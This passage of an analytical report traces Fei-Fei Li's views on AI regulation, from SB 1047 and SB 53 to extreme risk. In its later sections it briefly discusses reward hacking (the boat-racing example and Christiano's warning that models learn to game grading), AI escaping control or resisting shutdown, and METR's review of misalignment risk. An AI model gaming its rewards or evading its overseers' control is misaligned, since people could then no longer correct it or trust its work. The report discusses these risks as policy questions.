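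The report differs most from the op-ed on risks that nobody has yet observed. The group argued that policymakers should not wait for a disaster before acting on a well-founded prediction, and noted that people did not need to see a nuclear weapon used to know that it would do extensive harm. The group was unsure whether those who warn of the most extreme risks were right, but wrote that if they were, the consequences of inaction would be very serious. The June version added that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since March.

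| Issue | Li's op-ed, August 2024 | Working group, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by others | Liability for original developers would stifle innovation | Disclosure and incident reporting, with no new liability rule |
| Open-weight models | A shutdown requirement would devastate them | No shutdown requirement |
| Academic research | More public investment | Legal protection for outside researchers who test models |
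| Thresholds | A cutoff based on computing power or cost is arbitrary | Computing power is the best cost-based measure for now, ideally combined with others |
| Harms to address | Bias and deepfakes | A wide range, including weapons and loss of control |

The positions in the first three rows are compatible, because Li had objected to liability and shutdown rules and the group recommended neither. The positions in the last two rows differ. The group accepted a measure that Li had dismissed as arbitrary as a starting point, and it treated the harms missing from her op-ed as a reason to act. Li was one of three leaders and the group had other authors, so the text may reflect compromises and does not show which sentences she argued for. But she put her name to it, and it contains the concrete proposals that Marcus had found missing.

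### What SB 53 took from the report

Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July, a few weeks after the final report, he added rules on transparency and incident reporting and credited the working group. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each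 new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. The law also keeps CalCompute from the vetoed bill.

SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and it does not forbid developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It is also weaker on outside evaluation than the working group's report. Developers must disclose how they use third-party evaluators, but they do not have to use any.

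When Newsom signed SB 53, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes issued a joint statement that it "moves towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report. The praise was measured, but the law addressed catastrophic risk, used a computing threshold, and came from the same senator as SB 1047, which Li had opposed. The main provisions it left out were the liability and shutdown rules she had objected to in 2024. Her September 2026 call for independent oversight concerned the part of the report's advice that SB 53 had largely left voluntary.

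## What does Li mean by "science, not science fiction", and has her view of extreme risk moved?

Li adopted "science, not science fiction" as a slogan in February 2025, a little over four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. She was then co-leading the California working group. She published three principles for AI policy in the Financial Times a few days before giving the opening keynote at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments in Paris. Two other speakers at the 2018 hearing had drawn the same contrast, but Li went further than either in using it to set the long-term questions aside.

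### Three principles for AI policy

Li's first principle was that policy should follow science. She meant that policymakers should look at AI as it is now and ignore grand visions of the future, "whether utopia or apocalypse", according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. She wrote that chatbots and "co-pilot" programs, the assistants built into other software, "are not forms of intelligence with intentions, free will or consciousness". She argued that policymakers who understood this could avoid "the distraction of far-fetched scenarios" and focus on "vital challenges".

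She also wanted policy to be pragmatic instead of ideological, so that it would "minimise unintended consequences while incentivising innovation". Finally, she wanted it to empower "the entire AI ecosystem", including universities and open-source communities. She argued that limiting access to models and computing tools would slow progress most for researchers with little money. Her op-ed against SB 1047 had made the same complaints about unintended consequences, open-weight models and academic research, so she was also taking a side in a current dispute, even though the principles sound like neutral advice on method.

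According to The Current's *Fei Fei Li “Godmother of AI” Outlines 3 Fundamental Principles*, a newsletter summary of the article, Li thought policy should instead address AI's potential to give more people good medical care and to make existing biases worse. She suggested that bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for measurement standards, could supply accurate information about AI's real-world effects. After the summit, she said in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that governments should begin with "the humility to self educate", and that the best approach was to create guardrails while protecting innovation.

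Li had been working toward the slogan since at least December 2024, when she briefed the UN Security Council. In that briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (Li, 2024), she called for "evidence-based governance" and a global research agenda to inform it, and welcomed growing support for global safety standards. She listed algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as risks, and said that much about their scale and impact was still unknown. She didn't mention loss of control, even though the Council is responsible for international security.

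### The Paris keynote

In her February 10 keynote, Li said that sensationalism dominated the conversation about AI and produced misleading policies. According to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers*, also a TechCrunch repost, she asked for "a much more scientific method in assessing and measuring AI's capability and limitations". This version of the principle is better than the one in the Financial Times because Li asks policymakers to measure what systems can do, without telling them in advance which possibilities are far-fetched.

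She then asked governments to stop "hindering the upstream exploration of research" and concentrate on practical applications. That preference explains her opposition to SB 1047 better than the slogan does, because the bill placed duties on developers before they trained or released a model. Rules on applications suit the harms she usually discusses, such as biased loan software, which does its damage when a bank uses it. They suit extreme risk less well, because a thief could steal a dangerous model, or a company could lose control of one during internal testing, before there is any application to regulate.

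Much of the speech was about who gets to build AI. Li warned that if a handful of companies held the resources, the field would lose curiosity-driven research and open-source work. TechCrunch's reporter thought she sounded both pro-business and anti-Big Tech. She also predicted that historians would call this the first true era of AI and that it could have "civilizational consequences".

Vice President JD Vance told the same summit the next day that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". PBS (2025) contrasted his speech with Li's 2023 testimony to the Senate, in which she said that people could misuse AI to cause harm and that the federal government should lead in procuring and deploying it ethically. Both thought some worries about AI were overblown, but only Li asked for guardrails.

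### Can a system without intentions be dangerous?

One objection to the slogan came from Li's own institute. In the Stanford HAI article where she repeated it, Rob Reich, a senior fellow, accepted the claim on which she had based her principle, that AI consciousness and free will "remain science fiction rather than science". But he called it "a dangerous myopia" to dismiss safety concerns for the sake of faster development. He was criticizing the mood of the summit and did not name Li.

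He was right, because the usual argument for extreme risk doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to have free will. The boat-racing program that Brockman described to Congress had neither, and it still pursued a goal its designers had not intended. Whether a program has "intentions" is harder to settle, because the word has more than one meaning. The boat-racing program had none in the sense of a felt purpose. But even an ordinary chess program has intentions of a kind if the word means steering reliably toward some outcome and finding another route when something is in the way. Concern about losing control of a powerful system depends only on this second sense.

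Li's claim is more useful for correcting people who think their chatbot has feelings or wants something. She is well placed to make it, since one of her doctoral advisers, Christof Koch, was studying consciousness with Francis Crick at the time. She has since told Dawn Nakagawa of the Berggruen Institute that human consciousness is more like a continuum than an on-off state, according to a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026). If consciousness comes in degrees, it is harder to draw a firm line between systems that have it and systems that don't. That is no reason to think chatbots have any consciousness, and it makes little difference to whether they are safe.

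Her claim was also about chatbots and assistants, but companies now sell the same underlying models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Li anticipated this in the keynote, where she said AI was "going from an observer to an actor alongside us", according to English excerpts published by privacyux in *五億年智慧啟蒙*. Whether or not it has a mind, an agent can do damage that a system that only answers questions cannot.

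Her deeper reason for setting machine intentions aside seems to be moral. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a spring 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, she repeated her 2018 principle that machine values are human values and concluded that people have to develop and govern AI responsibly. This principle rightly holds a company responsible for selling a biased product, but it still doesn't cover a badly specified goal.

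### Her statements from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Li treated extreme risk as a legitimate topic but a lower priority. She said she respected the concern and that "intellectually, we should talk about all this", according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*. But she found other "catastrophic risks to society" more pressing, including misinformation, disruption to work, bias and loss of privacy. She also worried that the technology industry was gaining power while public research fell behind, since a single large model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. She had redefined "doomsday" in much the same way in 2018.

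Li went further in May 2024, when she said that worry about extinction was "blown out of control". In 2023 she had ranked the risk below others, which did not imply that it got too much attention. Her op-ed against SB 1047 followed three months later.

Li has been consistently skeptical of the concept of AGI. In September 2024, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI*, she described the old ambition of building machines that think like people as a scientific North Star, but did not think anyone could achieve it for a "holistic definition of human". In 2025 she rejected both doom and utopia, and the distinction between AI and AGI, in appearances that included the Ai4 conference, PBS's *Firing Line* and an interview with the journalist Mishal Husain. She had told Congress much the same about the distinction in 2018.

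She has a point about the term, which people define in many ways, but little about extreme risk depends on it. A system could help someone build a weapon, or escape its developer's control, while falling well short of a whole person. Someone can therefore doubt that a machine will ever match a human being and still worry a great deal about what it could do.

By 2026 she was talking more about the effect of extreme claims on the public. In June she complained that the "polarized extreme of doomism or total utopian" was crowding out thoughtful discussion, and that anxiety grew in its absence (CEOInterviews, *Fei-fei Li on AI public discourse*). She returned to the theme in an interview that Bloomberg published on August 19. *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that she criticized Silicon Valley's talk of human extinction and of AGI ruling over people, without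 naming any company, and said it distracted from real policy work. According to the same account, she also said that anyone who claims to know better than everyone else what is best for humanity is dangerous.

Li included herself in the criticism, but more narrowly. "We've done a bad job communicating with the public," she said, as quoted in PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI*. She did not say that she had helped spread fear of extinction or had been wrong to play it down. She also said that "everybody loses" if the United States does not show a positive attitude toward AI. The Bloomberg report cited a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more worried than excited about AI in daily life.

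Her diagnosis is partly convincing. She said people gain dignity and agency when AI helps them do something they could not do before, and lose both when it is about to take their job. The threat of losing a job is a good reason for anxiety, and it has nothing to do with extinction. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had denied that industry leaders' warnings were the main cause of public fear, and said the fairer criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Neither explanation settles whether the warnings are correct, and if they are, better communication would make people more worried.

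### The call for independent oversight

On September 22, 2026, Li told Bloomberg Television that companies should not be the only ones to assess the safety of their increasingly capable systems. According to 凤凰网's *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, she said a company's own researchers could test a particular model, but such tests could not replace broader standards set by government, industry and universities. She wanted independent and public bodies to create benchmarks, and industry and government to share responsibility.

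东方财富网's *李飞飞加入“AI减速”论战* (2026) presented Li's remarks as an entry in the debate over whether to slow AI down. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called for slower development of the most advanced models, and earlier on the day Li spoke, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the existential threat from AI was a hoax. In the reports, Li endorsed neither view. She said that any existential risk would depend on how people chose to develop, govern and use the technology, as with electricity, steam engines and modern transport, and that people had to stay in control.

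This is milder than "blown out of control". If the outcome depends on how people govern AI, then bad governance could presumably end in disaster, and Li didn't call that far-fetched. But she had criticized talk of extinction only a month earlier, so this doesn't show that she had changed her mind. The comparison with steam engines also leaves out the main disagreement. A boiler can explode, but it can't work around an engineer trying to shut it down. Researchers who worry about loss of control think a sufficiently capable AI might, so they would agree that people must stay in control but ask how they could.

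Li's position on oversight has become more specific, while her priorities look much as they did in 2023. In Paris she asked for better measurement but said little about who should do it. She has since said that developers cannot be left to do it alone, in line with the California working group's 2025 recommendation.

### Extreme risk as something to measure

The best argument for the slogan is that rules based on a wrong prediction may burden small research groups or block useful open-weight models while missing the dangers that do arise. Vivid stories are a poor guide to probability, and legislators have limited time. Riana Pfefferkorn, an HAI policy fellow, reported approvingly from Paris that safety researchers there were seriously engaged with present-day harms and had moved beyond hypothetical ones.

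But evidence does not have to mean harm that has already happened. Li's working group advised acting on future risks even though its March 2025 draft called the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons "inconclusive", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Stanford HAI has taken a similar position on Li's specialty, world models, which are systems that predict how a physical environment will change in response to an action. *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* describes an HAI brief on these systems. HAI's researchers warned that time to get ahead of the technology was running out fast.

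People also now study extreme risk using the methods Li recommends. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

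Li could fairly cite this review. A month after she had asked for this kind of check, an outside body examined a company's assessment of itself and agreed that the present danger was low. But developers are working hardest to increase capabilities. If models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, policymakers need to plan for the next models, and the advice to concentrate on current AI makes that harder.

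Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This is the same problem as in the boat-racing example, but in far more capable systems, and it doesn't depend on the models being conscious.

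Li's best reply would be that Christiano's warning is a forecast, that other experts disagree, and that METR's review found the risk from one leading company's models to be low. She could add that drastic rules might leave AI in the hands of the few companies able to comply with them, a danger she has warned about for years. This is a reasonable case against some particular laws but a weaker one against preparing, because a takeover could not be undone and METR doubted that current methods would give enough warning. The independent benchmarks she asked for in September would help in either case, if they test for loss of control as well as bias and reliability.

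Li's record as a forecaster is hard to judge because she has made few predictions with dates, unlike Christiano, whose predictions can be checked at the end of 2029. Her predictions mostly concern which problems deserve attention, and no event would clearly prove her wrong. In the August interview she said she had not foreseen that AI would redefine a whole civilization. That admission should lower confidence in anyone's sense of what is far-fetched, including hers. She also agreed that world models might be roughly where chatbots were in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT came out, but she did not say when she expected a world-model equivalent.
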